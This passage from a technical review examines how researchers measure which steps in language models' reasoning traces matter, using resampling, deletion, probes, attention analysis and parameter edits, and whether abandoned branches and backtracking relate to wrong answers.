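whereas the chance that the model would have succeeded without ever writing the step is

P(correct | step never written, later text written without it).

A sentence can be important to how the model reaches an answer and still be unnecessary in the finished trace. In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, the proposal to convert the number to decimal had the highest counterfactual importance of any sentence. But once the trace contains the conversion and its result, an experimenter could probably delete the proposal without changing the answer. Plans, questions and failed attempts are all easy to delete in this way if later steps already include what the model gained from them.

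A calculation may also be removable because the model can sometimes work out the missing intermediate result internally while it produces the answer. The answer then still depends on that result, even though the trace doesn't contain it. Nikankin and colleagues excluded problems that the model could usually solve with no trace, but a model that needs a trace for the whole problem may still be able to do one or two of the steps without it.

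Because a trace can have several cores, whether a step is labelled "removable" depends on which other steps remain, and a different order of deletion might have kept that step and dropped another. The average size of a core indicates how redundant traces are, but a single core is a poor guide to which steps the model used. In their examples, Nikankin and colleagues could remove a complete algebraic factorisation but not the sentence "Let's compute vectors." Still, these labels were regular enough for them to train classifiers that predict the labels from the model's internal activity.

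A core may also be a text that the model would never write. The attainability condition is a weak safeguard against this. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so one abrupt jump between two ordinary sentences barely affects it. The condition also compares the core with a bare answer to a hard problem, and the model is extremely unlikely to write such an answer. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 barely changed the size of the cores, which grew only at 0.99. Macar and colleagues found that models sometimes respond differently to text they would not have written, so a model's answer from an edited trace may not show how it used the original.

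The largest gap in the evidence on abandoned branches comes from the choice of traces. Nikankin and colleagues started only from traces that led to the correct answer, so deleting a branch could not correct a mistake. Their experiment can show that a branch was removable, but not whether it had made a correct answer less likely. Detecting that harm requires deleting such branches from traces that still have a substantial chance of ending in a wrong answer.

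## Whether important steps can be recognised from the text or from inside the model

Resampling every sentence of a single trace can take more than 14,000 continuations. Picking out the important steps by reading the text, or by applying a small classifier to the model's internal activity, would take far less computation. If even a careful reader cannot tell which steps mattered, a readable trace is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

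### Judges and critics that read the text

Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, to rate the advantage of a step in a trace between −1 and 1. They gave each model the question, its correct answer, the complete trace and the step to rate. They used these models, which they call judges, without training them for the task. They also fine-tuned the same four models as critics, which learned to predict, after each step, the chance of reaching the trace's final answer. The critic's estimate of the advantage is the difference between two consecutive predictions.

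Du and colleagues compared these ratings with the consequential steps they had found by resampling, mainly in traces from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off. They trained the critics on four fifths of the data from five sets of mathematics problems, then tested judges and critics on the remaining fifth and on AMC 23, a competition set not used in training.

Only 1.8 per cent of the steps in the main test were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve instead of accuracy. It is calculated by going down the list of steps from the highest rated to the lowest. At each point, precision is the share of the steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. The area is the average precision across all levels of recall.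 A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.018, the share of steps that are consequential.

Even a perfect reader could not score 1, because the labels contain sampling errors. Du and colleagues estimated a realistic maximum, the noise ceiling, by splitting the continuations in half. They ranked the steps by the advantages measured in one half and scored that ranking against labels from the other. The ceiling was about 0.6.

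The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. On AMC 23 it scored 0.080, about a sixth of the ceiling there. The smallest judge scored barely above chance. Since larger judges scored higher, a much larger model might do better.

Training helped considerably, but mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives the critics' results in the main test.

| Measure | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
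|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Share of the top-rated 0.5 per cent of steps that were consequential | 8–16% | 55–60% |
| Noise ceiling for that share | 72% | 61–62% |

The critics' most confident choices in wrong traces were almost as accurate as the noise in the labels allowed, but most of their choices in correct traces were wrong. The 1.7-billion-parameter critic did about as well as the 27-billion-parameter one.

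Du and colleagues warn that part of this gap may be spurious. In wrong traces, the steps that state the final answer are often consequential, and a critic can easily learn to flag them. An obvious mistake may also be easier to spot than the step that makes a solution work.

The gap also appears only with self-advantage, which measures progress towards the trace's own answer. When Du and colleagues instead used advantage towards the correct answer, the critics did at least as well on correct traces as on wrong ones, relative to chance. Their overall scores were much lower, between 0.028 and 0.092 against a ceiling of 0.60, although larger critics now did better. The labels still count large rises and large falls alike, so even this version does not test whether critics can distinguish helpful steps from harmful ones.

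Long reasoning traces were even harder. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on, the best critic reached 0.066 on competition problems, compared with a ceiling of about 0.3.

Important steps are hard to recognise from the text partly because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the trace does not contain. In the train example, "Wait, 3 on each side" has an advantage of 0.60 because the model usually fails to correct itself at that point. A model that nearly always corrected itself there could write the same trace, but the sentence would then have an advantage close to zero. A reader would need to know how often the particular model corrects itself at that point to tell the two cases apart.

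### Probes on internal activity

Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the steps that their deletion tests had labelled as removable from those that had stayed in the core. For each step, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers each layer computes for each token) over the step's tokens and passed the result to a small neural network. The test contained equal numbers of both kinds of step, so guessing would be right half of the time. The probes were right in 80 to 84 per cent of cases across all five models and both sets of problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which classified the same kinds of step from the text, was right in at most 60 per cent, even when it was given the question and the surrounding trace.

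These models process text from left to right, so a step's activations contain no information from later steps. The probe can therefore often predict that a step will be removable before the model has written the text that makes it removable.

The accuracy of the probes fell by 8 to 25 percentage points when the model processed a step without the question or the preceding reasoning. This makes sense because a sentence such as "Then compute their average" may be essential in one trace and redundant in another.

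The comparison with Gemini is not quite fair, because the probes learned from labelled examples and Gemini was given only instructions. Nikankin and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text, using word frequencies, sentence embeddings or a small language model called ModernBERT. These classifiers generally did better than Gemini but worse than the probes.

Another of their experiments suggests that the text contains more of this information than Gemini's result implies. They passed each model's traces through the other models and trained new probes on those models' activations. These probes were as accurate as the ones trained on the model that wrote the trace. The other models received only the text, so the text must be enough to recognise most of these steps, given a suitable way to process it.

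Nikankin and colleagues applied probes trained on one model to another, using a linear mapping to translate activations between the two. Accuracy fell sharply, to between 50 and 70 per cent, and was highest between models of the same family. Different models may represent the information differently, or the mapping may lose part of it.

The original labels came from a deletion method that used the model's internals, so the probes might simply have learned to imitate that method. Nikankin and colleagues checked this by training probes on labels from random-order deletion. These probes were right in 75 to 83 per cent of cases, which makes that explanation unlikely. A regression on visible features such as the step's length, position and wording performed worse than the probes, but it was linear and the probes were not, which may account for some of the difference.

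The accuracy of about 80 per cent is probably a little optimistic. Nikankin and colleagues tested only clear cases and left out the steps between the two extremes, which made up roughly half of the steps in the part of the trace they analysed. They also say they split the data by step, so sentences from one trace could appear in both the training and the test data, and they report the best test result from any stage of training.

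The two studies label importance differently, so we can't conclude from these figures that probes are many times better than the critics in Du and colleagues' study. In the train trace, "Wait, 3 on each side" has the largest advantage of any step, but an experimenter could delete it once "5 × 6 = 30" is there. The studies also differ in the share of steps that are important. If 18 of 1,000 steps are consequential, a classifier that correctly identifies 80 per cent of consequential steps and 80 per cent of the rest would flag about 14 of the 18, along with about 196 others. Only about 7 per cent of the flagged steps would be consequential, even though the classifier would be right 80 per cent of the time.

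Probes can also learn to predict resampling scores directly. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) reports that small probes on a model's activations can identify the sentences that matter by this measure, using a tiny fraction of the compute that resampling needs. According to the paper, this suggests that the scores reflect real properties of the model's computation rather than artefacts of the measurement.

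Successful prediction only weakly supports that conclusion, because activations also reveal what type of sentence the model is writing. Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their model's last-layer activations, and it identified their eight sentence types fairly well, scoring 0.71 out of 1. Plans tend to have higher resampling scores than calculations, so a probe could predict importance to some extent just by recognising plans. A stricter test would be to see whether the probe can distinguish important plans from unimportant ones.

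### Receiver heads

Language models pass information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each. Bogdan and colleagues looked for what they call receiver heads, which focus on a few sentences in a trace. They hypothesised that important sentences influence later text through these heads.

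For every head, they calculated how much attention each sentence received on average from later sentences, leaving out the closest ones. They then measured how unevenly the head distributed its attention, using kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / variance²

Here x is the attention that a sentence receives. If half the sentences receive one amount and the other half receive a lower amount, the kurtosis is 1. If one sentence in 100 receives a high amount and the other 99 all receive the same lower amount, the kurtosis is 98.

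Some heads were consistently selective. When Bogdan and colleagues split the problems into two halves, a head's kurtosis in one half correlated with its kurtosis in the other at 0.67. The 16 most selective heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the correlation among randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this overlap is not specific to receiver heads.

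These receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and little to calculations. This partly matches the resampling results, where plans and doubts also ranked high but self-checks ranked low. The match is weak for individual sentences. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences in resampling (0.22 on average), although the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces.

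A sentence's position also affects its score. Because the attention weights add up to 1, attention to a sentence late in the trace is diluted by the larger amount of text before it. But a late sentence is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, and heads tend to give more weight to nearby text. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why these two effects should cancel out. They corrected for position only by leaving out the closest sentences, though their exploratory checks gave no sign that position effects invalidated the findings.

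High attention to a sentence does not prove that the sentence had an effect, and the heads might not matter for reasoning at all. To test whether they do, Bogdan and colleagues switched them off and had R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solve 32 problems 16 times each. For comparison, they switched off equal numbers of other heads in the same layers. With all heads working, the model was correct 64.1 per cent of the time.

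| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 128 receiver heads or 128 other heads had no significant effect. A clear difference appeared only when 512 were switched off, more than a quarter of the model's 1,920 heads. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but this experiment does not test whether the sentences they focus on are the important ones.

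### Blocking attention to one sentence

To test a sentence by attention suppression, Bogdan and colleagues kept the whole trace but blocked attention to that sentence in every head and layer. They measured how much this changed the model's prediction for each later token, using KL divergence, and averaged the logarithm of the divergence over each later sentence. A large value means that the model relied directly on the blocked sentence when it predicted the later one.

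In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, this test linked the end of the abandoned first attempt to much later text. Sentence 12, where the model decides to check its answer of 20, had a strong direct effect on sentence 43, where the new method gives 19. It also affected sentence 66, which gives leading zeros as a possible explanation for the difference. But the test measures only changes in the predicted words, so it cannot show whether this influence made the correct answer more likely.

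Across the 20 traces, the sentence-to-sentence effects measured by attention suppression and by resampling had an average correlation of 0.20, which rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects, which suppression is meant to exclude. Even so, the two methods will often rank two earlier sentences differently by their influence on a later one.

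They also caution that suppression gives the model an unnatural input. In the same trace, the model writes "Wait, but earlier I thought it would be 20 bits". If the experimenter blocks the sentence with that answer, the later remark refers to something the model can no longer access. The model's predictions may change partly because of this mismatch, which would make the blocked sentence look more important than it was.

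### Suppressing a step in the model's parameters

After an edit to a trace, the later text can make up for the missing step, whether the experimenter keeps that text or the model rewrites it. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, avoid this by changing the model instead. For each step, they:

1. take the trace up to just before the step and record the answer the model gives when forced to answer there;
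2. adjust the model's parameters to make it less likely to write the step at that point, while keeping its predictions on other traces close to normal;
3. measure how much the model's confidence in the recorded answer changes.

If ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the recorded answer a, given the prefix h, the credit of the step is

credit = |ℓ(a | h, original model) − ℓ(a | h, altered model)|.

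The model may already be preparing the next step when it predicts an answer. If that preparation supports the answer, suppressing the step should change the model's confidence.

To test the scores, Li and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy stayed higher than when they chose the steps by attention or by the model's uncertainty while writing them, especially when they deleted a large share of the trace. Suppressing high-scoring steps also changed the model's answers much more often than suppressing low-scoring steps. It did not lower accuracy on unrelated questions any more than suppressing low-scoring steps did, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the difference.

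When used to study abandoned branches, this measure, like the KL divergence, does not show whether a step helped or harmed, and it may also undervalue sudden corrections. In the train trace, the model would probably answer 15 if forced to answer just before "Wait, 3 on each side". If it was not yet preparing the correction, suppressing that sentence might barely affect its confidence in 15, even though the sentence corrects the solution.

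Altering the model for every step takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict from the text which steps would be in the top 40 per cent. They then used its predictions to train R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to write shorter traces. On six sets of mathematics problems, the average response fell from 6,557 to 2,491 tokens, and accuracy rose from 69.4 to 73.9 per cent. An existing method that rewards correct, short answers without scoring individual steps reached 73.7 per cent with 4,233 tokens. Compared with that method, the step scores seem to have mainly shortened the responses, with little effect on accuracy.

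### Removing internal concepts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside five open models to see whether a trace draws on the same internal concepts as an answer given without one. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break down a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. They identified the concepts that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after a trace, removed these shared concepts from the direct answer, and measured the effect:

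Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared concepts removed)

Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts, which had almost no effect. The drop was usually largest in the middle to late layers.

The overlap between the two sets of concepts was a poor predictor of the size of this effect. Among cases with above-average overlap, only about 54 per cent also had an above-average effect, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Some concepts that affected the answer did not appear in the words of the trace. Looking for similarities between a trace and the model's internal activity therefore cannot replace an intervention.

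Wang and colleagues tested traces as a whole, so their results do not identify individual steps. They also included only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a trace, which excludes every case where the reasoning changed the answer. A failed attempt or a correction would have made the most difference in those cases.

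## What large collections of traces show about abandoned branches

Researchers can also study abandoned branches without altering any traces. They collect thousands of traces, mark where the model changed direction, and compare the traces that ended correctly with those that didn't. This method is easy enough to apply to many models and questions, but it measures only associations. If failed traces contain more abandoned branches, the branches may have caused the failure, or the model may have abandoned them because it was already failing.

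### Underthinking

In January 2025, Wang and colleagues reported how two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, handled competition mathematics and graduate-level science problems. On average, wrong responses contained 418 per cent more changes of direction than correct ones and were 225 per cent longer. The researchers took this as a sign of underthinking, or dropping good ideas too early.

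The researchers used two judge models, which were given the correct answer, and counted a line of thought as correct if either judge was fully confident that it could lead to that answer. By this measure, more than 70 per cent of wrong responses contained at least one correct line of thought, often among the first few.

That figure is probably too high, because the judges accepted about 18 per cent of wrong lines of thought when tested. At that rate, a response with ten wrong lines has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one that the judges accept, if their errors are independent. The judges were also tested on the last line of thought in each response, which may be easier to judge than an early fragment. Wang and colleagues report the share of good abandoned lines only for wrong responses, and correct responses may drop good lines just as often.

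They also defined an underthinking score. If a wrong response has T tokens and its first correct line of thought ends at token T̂, the score is

1 − T̂ / T.

In the main example, the first line ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the score is 0.95. A response without any correct line scores zero. The average score had no consistent relation to accuracy. R1 was more accurate than QwQ on both the hardest MATH-500 problems and AIME 2024, but its average score was higher than QwQ's on the MATH-500 problems (0.65 against 0.58) and lower on AIME 2024 (0.37 against 0.65).

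Wang and colleagues then tried to make models switch between lines of thought less often. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a numerical score, which it uses to compute probabilities. They subtracted 3 from the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, which divides the odds of such a word by about 20.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words per response | Switching words with penalty |
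|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ, GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every case, but not in proportion to the fall in switching. The largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching words, while R1 cut its switching words by more than half and gained one point. If premature switching were a major cause of errors, R1 should have gained more.

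In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted lines of thought shorter than 100 tokens in six models and found more of them on harder problems and in wrong answers. This count doesn't show that the models abandoned good ideas, because a short line may just be a dead end that the model dropped quickly.

Zhang and colleagues object to a general penalty because it also discourages justified changes of direction. In their method, a second model rates each line of thought when the first model leaves it. If the rating is above 0.7, a program returns the first model to the end of that line and adds a prompt to pursue it further. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 63.3 to 73.3 per cent for QwQ-32B and from 30.0 to 53.3 per cent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

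These gains may be less certain than they look. The paper describes averages over 32 responses per question, but all ten AIME results with the new method are exact multiples of one thirtieth, as they would be if the model had attempted each of 30 problems once. In that case, a ten-point gain means three more problems solved. The ratings also add outside information about which lines of reasoning are promising, so the gains don't show that the first model could have chosen better on its own.

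### Hard questions cause both detours and errors

Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both found that models switch approaches more on harder problems. Models also get harder problems wrong more often, so abandoned branches will correlate with errors even if the branches do no harm, and can do so even if the branches help.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model writes 100 traces for an easy question and 100 for a hard one, and a detour raises the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points on each question.

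| Question | Traces without a detour | Correct | Traces with a detour | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Hard | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Both together | 110 | 78 (71%) | 90 | 41 (46%) |

In the combined figures, traces with a detour are 25 points less accurate because most of them come from the hard question. To separate the effect of detours from the difficulty of the question, researchers have to sample many traces for each question and compare the correct traces with the wrong ones within each question. Feng and colleagues do this with their Failed-Step Fraction, the share of a trace's steps that belong to abandoned attempts.

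Comparing runs on the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but two runs can still diverge early. An early mistake gives the model more to abandon and lowers its chance of success, whether or not abandoning a branch has any effect of its own.

### Following a search on puzzles with checkable solutions

A program could check whether an abandoned branch in Li and colleagues' three tasks could still succeed, so they did not need judges. The tasks were ZebraLogic, logic puzzles about who lives in which house; the 24 Game, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24; and PlanBench, where it must plan a sequence of actions such as stacking blocks.

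To build a tree of a trace, the ARBOR method puts every step into a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" count as the same result. It also updates the state of the search with each step it adds. In a logic puzzle, the state is everything the model has placed so far. In the 24 Game, it includes the numbers still unused, and in a planning task, it is the set of facts that hold after the planned actions.

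To check a branch, the program compares its state with the puzzle's only solution, tries the remaining arithmetic, or runs a planner. A branch that passes is viable, and leaving it counts as abandonment even if the model returns to it later. The table covers 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B.

| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces in which the model abandons a viable branch | 44% | 60% | 38% |
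| Abandoned viable branches it returns to | 43% | 71% | 22% |
| Viable branches it returns to after wrongly rejecting them | 21% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Typical share of the trace spent away from an abandoned branch | 23% | 13% | 38% |

A model is much more likely to return to a viable branch it drifted away from than to one it declared impossible.

Abandoned branches used many tokens but had no clear link to wrong answers. The odds of a wrong answer were 1.07 times as high in traces with an abandoned viable branch as in traces of the same length on the same task, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When traces of the same question were compared, across the 785 questions with both correct and wrong traces, the odds were 0.83 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 0.69 to 1.02). Li and colleagues explain that the model usually still reaches the answer, either by returning to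 the abandoned branch or by another route.

Unnoticed mistakes were much more strongly linked to wrong answers. When a trace contained a result that the established facts ruled out, the odds of a wrong answer were 4.6 times as high as in other traces of the same question. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of these mistakes. *ReasoningFlow* reports a similar result for mathematics and science questions. In its graphs of reasoning models' traces, the final answer does not build on most of the erroneous steps. But the graphs record links in the text, which the paper found do not match the causal dependencies measured inside a model. An error could therefore still have influenced the answer even if the answer doesn't build on it in the text.

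There are reasons to be cautious about the conclusion that abandonment costs tokens but not correctness:

- The average hides differences between tasks. Traces with an abandoned viable branch were less likely to end wrong on the 24 Game and more likely to end wrong on PlanBench.
- Comparing traces of equal length leaves out any harm that abandonment does by making a trace longer.
- The comparison excludes traces that ran out of tokens. On ZebraLogic, where the limit was 8,192 tokens, 27 per cent of traces did, so a long detour could easily cost the model its answer.
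- Four expert annotators confirmed only 32 per cent of ARBOR's abandonment labels, although the text of a trace rarely settles whether a branch was still viable.

Models also stay too long in branches that can't succeed. On questions where some traces finished and others ran out of tokens, the unfinished traces typically spent about twice as many tokens in dead branches as the finished ones. This fits the earlier finding that about half of the switches marked by words such as "alternatively" leave a dead branch. A model that switched less would spend even longer in dead branches. Larger models abandoned viable branches at about the same rate as smaller ones, across sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

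The exception is a new attempt after the model already has a complete correct solution. Li and colleagues found such a solution in 17 per cent of failing traces on ZebraLogic, 31 per cent on the 24 Game and 15 per cent on PlanBench. Of the 24 Game traces that contained one, 54 per cent ended with a wrong answer and 34 per cent ran out of tokens. When a model abandons an unfinished branch, another route may work just as well, but a new attempt after a correct solution can only confirm that solution or lose it.

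Traces with a new attempt after a correct solution were far less likely to end wrong than other traces, so the odds of failure don't show this loss. A model can only make such an attempt once it has found a correct solution, and most traces that contain a correct solution also end correctly. ARBOR labelled a new attempt in only 24 per cent of the failing traces that had contained a correct solution. In the others, the model lost the solution in some other way. The model has no confirmation that its solution is correct, so the same habit of trying again may correct a wrong answer in another trace.

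### Early repairs and late bursts

*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examines when models backtrack. It uses 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems, 6,000 in total. The same model, with thinking turned off, labelled every line and gave it a backtracking score. Saying that a calculation needs rechecking scores low, while abandoning an approach because of a contradiction scores high. Backtracks that start within 500 words of each other belong to the same burst.

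The table uses moderately strict thresholds for what counts as a backtrack. It counts only bursts with at least two backtracks.

| | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with any backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% | 81–84% | 98–99% |
| Typical position of the first backtrack | 2,500 words | 3,500 words | 2,100 words | 3,500 words |
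| Bursts per trace | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 | 1.3–1.4 | 3.3–3.4 |
| Lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% | 1.0–1.2% | 5.0–5.3% |

Most correct traces contain at least one backtrack, so backtracking alone is a poor sign of failure. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs are compatible with success, but that repeated bursts late in a trace suggest the model is no longer making progress. They found the same pattern in 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

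Their main comparisons pool traces from different problems, though, and a problem that the model almost always fails contributes nearly 100 wrong traces and hardly any correct ones. Some of the gap between correct and wrong traces must therefore come from differences in problem difficulty. Correct traces also tend to be shorter, which leaves less room for a first backtrack to come late.

The late bursts may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. A model that has found a convincing answer usually makes a few checks and stops, while a model that hasn't found one keeps revising. If that explains the bursts, suppressing them would not supply the missing solution. They may still help to predict which traces will fail, but so does length. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 73.2 per cent across all traces and 80.6 per cent among those of up to 12,000 words.

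### Changes of answer in a model that reasons without words

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, found the opposite association in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that does not write a trace. Huginn passes its internal state through the same group of layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can read off the answer it would give after each one.

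Cui and Ye gave a model 260 multiple-choice questions and 30 passes per question. They counted a change of answer when one option led for at least three passes and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34 per cent higher than in the rest. For example, when asked how starfish are classified, the model first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". The abandoned option was the wrong one closest in meaning to the question in 72 per cent of the changes, and the new option was correct in 52 per cent.

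The contrast with written traces is probably due in part to Huginn's fixed number of passes. A model that writes a trace can keep going when it is stuck, so its traces contain more changes of direction on the questions it fails. Huginn's first choices also seem to have been quick guesses based on similar wording, which are usually worth abandoning, whereas a branch in a written trace may contain pages of sound work. Another possibility is that a written mistake remains in the text for the model to read again, but Cui and Ye did not test this.

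This comparison is also between different questions, and those with a tempting wrong option may differ in other ways from those where the model never changes its answer. The result comes from one small model, but it shows that frequent changes of answer do not always come with more errors.

### Alternative readings of the question

The studies above mostly concern different methods or attempts at a solution. Considering another reading of the question could have a different effect. The closest large-scale evidence comes from abductive reasoning, the search for the explanation that best fits a set of observations, as in diagnosing an illness or solving a crime.

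In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 27 datasets. For the tasks with written reasoning, they used another model to divide each trace into steps and count the distinct explanations in it. They then compared correct and wrong traces within each dataset. Around the middle, wrong traces raised more new explanations and contained more doubt and backtracking than correct ones. In a comparison of three of the models, the explanations in wrong traces were also more varied.

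Correct traces scored higher for comparing explanations with one another, at 0.62 against 0.52. This result is not independent of the one on the number of explanations, so the two together don't establish that models should consider fewer explanations and compare them more thoroughly. On tasks where the model proposes its own explanations, the score is the number of comparisons divided by the number of possible pairs. A trace that raises more explanations can therefore score lower even if it makes more comparisons. For example, two comparisons among three explanations score 2/3, while four among five score 4/10.

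Difficulty is again a problem, because it can vary greatly between questions in the same dataset. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that longer traces tend to come from harder cases. Traces with many explanations probably do too.

A training experiment provides evidence that the number of explanations does not determine accuracy. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on abductive tasks in two ways. One rewarded only correct answers, while the other also rewarded the model for traces in which it accounted for more of the evidence and reasoned from that evidence to an explanation.

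| | Explanations per trace | Average accuracy on 11 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.22 | 46.8% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 1.16 | 50.6% |
| Reward for correct answers and use of evidence | 1.53 | 54.1% |

Accuracy improved whether the number of explanations rose or fell. The gain was larger when the number rose, but the training that produced more explanations also changed how the model used the evidence, so the extra explanations may not have contributed to the gain.

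Even a clear result about explanations would not settle the question about readings, because a different reading changes the problem being solved, while rival explanations are different answers to the same problem. In the trace about the robe, misreading "half that much" would have led to a wrong answer even with correct arithmetic.

No study appears to have isolated abandoned readings of a problem and measured whether they are associated with better or worse answers. ARBOR's tasks have precise rules, which leave little room for legitimate alternative readings, though models still misread them. Among traces with wrong answers that none of their failure types explained, Li and colleagues found a misread clue or starting position in about four fifths, and misreadings were about as common in the other wrong traces. The model never corrected these misreadings, so they provide no evidence about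 readings that a model considers and then drops.

A useful study would sample many traces for each ambiguous question and record which reading came first. If the model starts with the intended reading, considering another can at best confirm the first and may lead the model away from it. If it starts with the wrong reading, as in the train example, it has to abandon that reading to reach the correct answer. The average effect of considering another reading could be close to zero even if the effect was large in each case.

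## Cutting abandoned branches out of a trace

Comparing unaltered traces can't show whether abandoned branches cause wrong answers. To test that, researchers have to remove a branch and see whether the model does better without it. Feng and colleagues did this after measuring how strongly abandoned branches correlate with wrong answers.

### The Failed-Step Fraction

The traces came from ten models: DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its output, three Qwen3 models, two gpt-oss models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. The questions were 300 competition problems from HARP, 50 from each of six difficulty levels, and the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question 16 times.

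Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, then drew each trace as a graph and marked the failed steps. An arrow from one step to another meant that the later step used information from the earlier one, so the arrow to a new attempt came from the step where it branched off rather than from the dead end before it. The Failed-Step Fraction (FSF) is the share of steps marked as failed.

In the train example, steps 1 and 2 belong to the abandoned branch, so the trace has an FSF of 2/5 if we leave out the nodes for the question and the final answer.

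Feng and colleagues compared each trace with the average for its question. Suppose the 16 traces for a question have an average FSF of 0.20 and 12 of them are correct. A correct trace with an FSF of 0.10 is then 0.10 below the average FSF and 0.25 above the average accuracy. They correlated these differences across all questions except those the model always or never solved.

All ten models were more accurate when FSF was lower, on both the mathematics and the science questions. This link was most consistent on the harder mathematics problems. Shorter traces and less reviewing of earlier steps also tended to accompany correct answers, but less consistently. Claude, for example, was more often right on mathematics problems when it reviewed more. The position of the first failed step made little or no difference.

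This seems to conflict with the puzzle study by Li and colleagues, where traces that abandoned a viable branch were no more likely to end wrong. But FSF also counts steps in branches that could never have worked, and unfinished puzzle traces had spent longer in those branches than finished ones.

The correlation doesn't have to mean that failed steps cause wrong answers, since an early mistake could cause both. Feng and colleagues also sampled traces at four temperatures. A higher temperature makes sampling more random, which could lead to both more failed attempts and more errors. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because they found the same correlation in Claude, which they ran at a single temperature.

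### Choosing among 64 answers

Feng and colleagues then had each model write 64 traces per question on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, and took the answer from the trace with the lowest FSF. This raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 5 to 13 percentage points compared with picking a trace at random, and it also raised every model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Claude, which drew the graphs, was not shown the correct answers and was the weakest of the ten models at mathematics, so it is unlikely to have solved the problems itself.

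AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 5 to 13 points is about 1.5 to 4 problems. The error bars don't reflect how few problems there are, because they come from resampling the 64 traces for each problem, not the problems. Feng and colleagues also didn't compare FSF with a majority vote, a common way to choose among many answers.

They describe the gains as causal evidence because they changed the rule for choosing an answer. This shows that the rule caused the better choices, but it doesn't show that failed steps cause wrong answers, because the traces themselves were unchanged. Suppose half of a model's traces find the right method early and have few failed steps, while the other half never find it and make many failed attempts. Choosing the trace with the fewest failed steps will then pick a correct answer even if failed steps do no harm. Deleting the failed steps from the other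 traces would not supply the missing method.

Predictors of this kind can also fail on a different set of questions. Short traces were more likely to be correct in the original test, but when Feng and colleagues repeated it on 180 of the harder HARP problems, choosing the shortest trace, or the one with the least reviewing, reduced the accuracy of the Qwen models to zero. They suspect that these models had seen the problems during training.

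### Removing a branch and continuing

For the editing experiment, Feng and colleagues took 80 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b that had ended in wrong answers to HARP problems. Claude marked where each failed branch began and quoted the first 20 words of every step so that a program could find the branch in the text.

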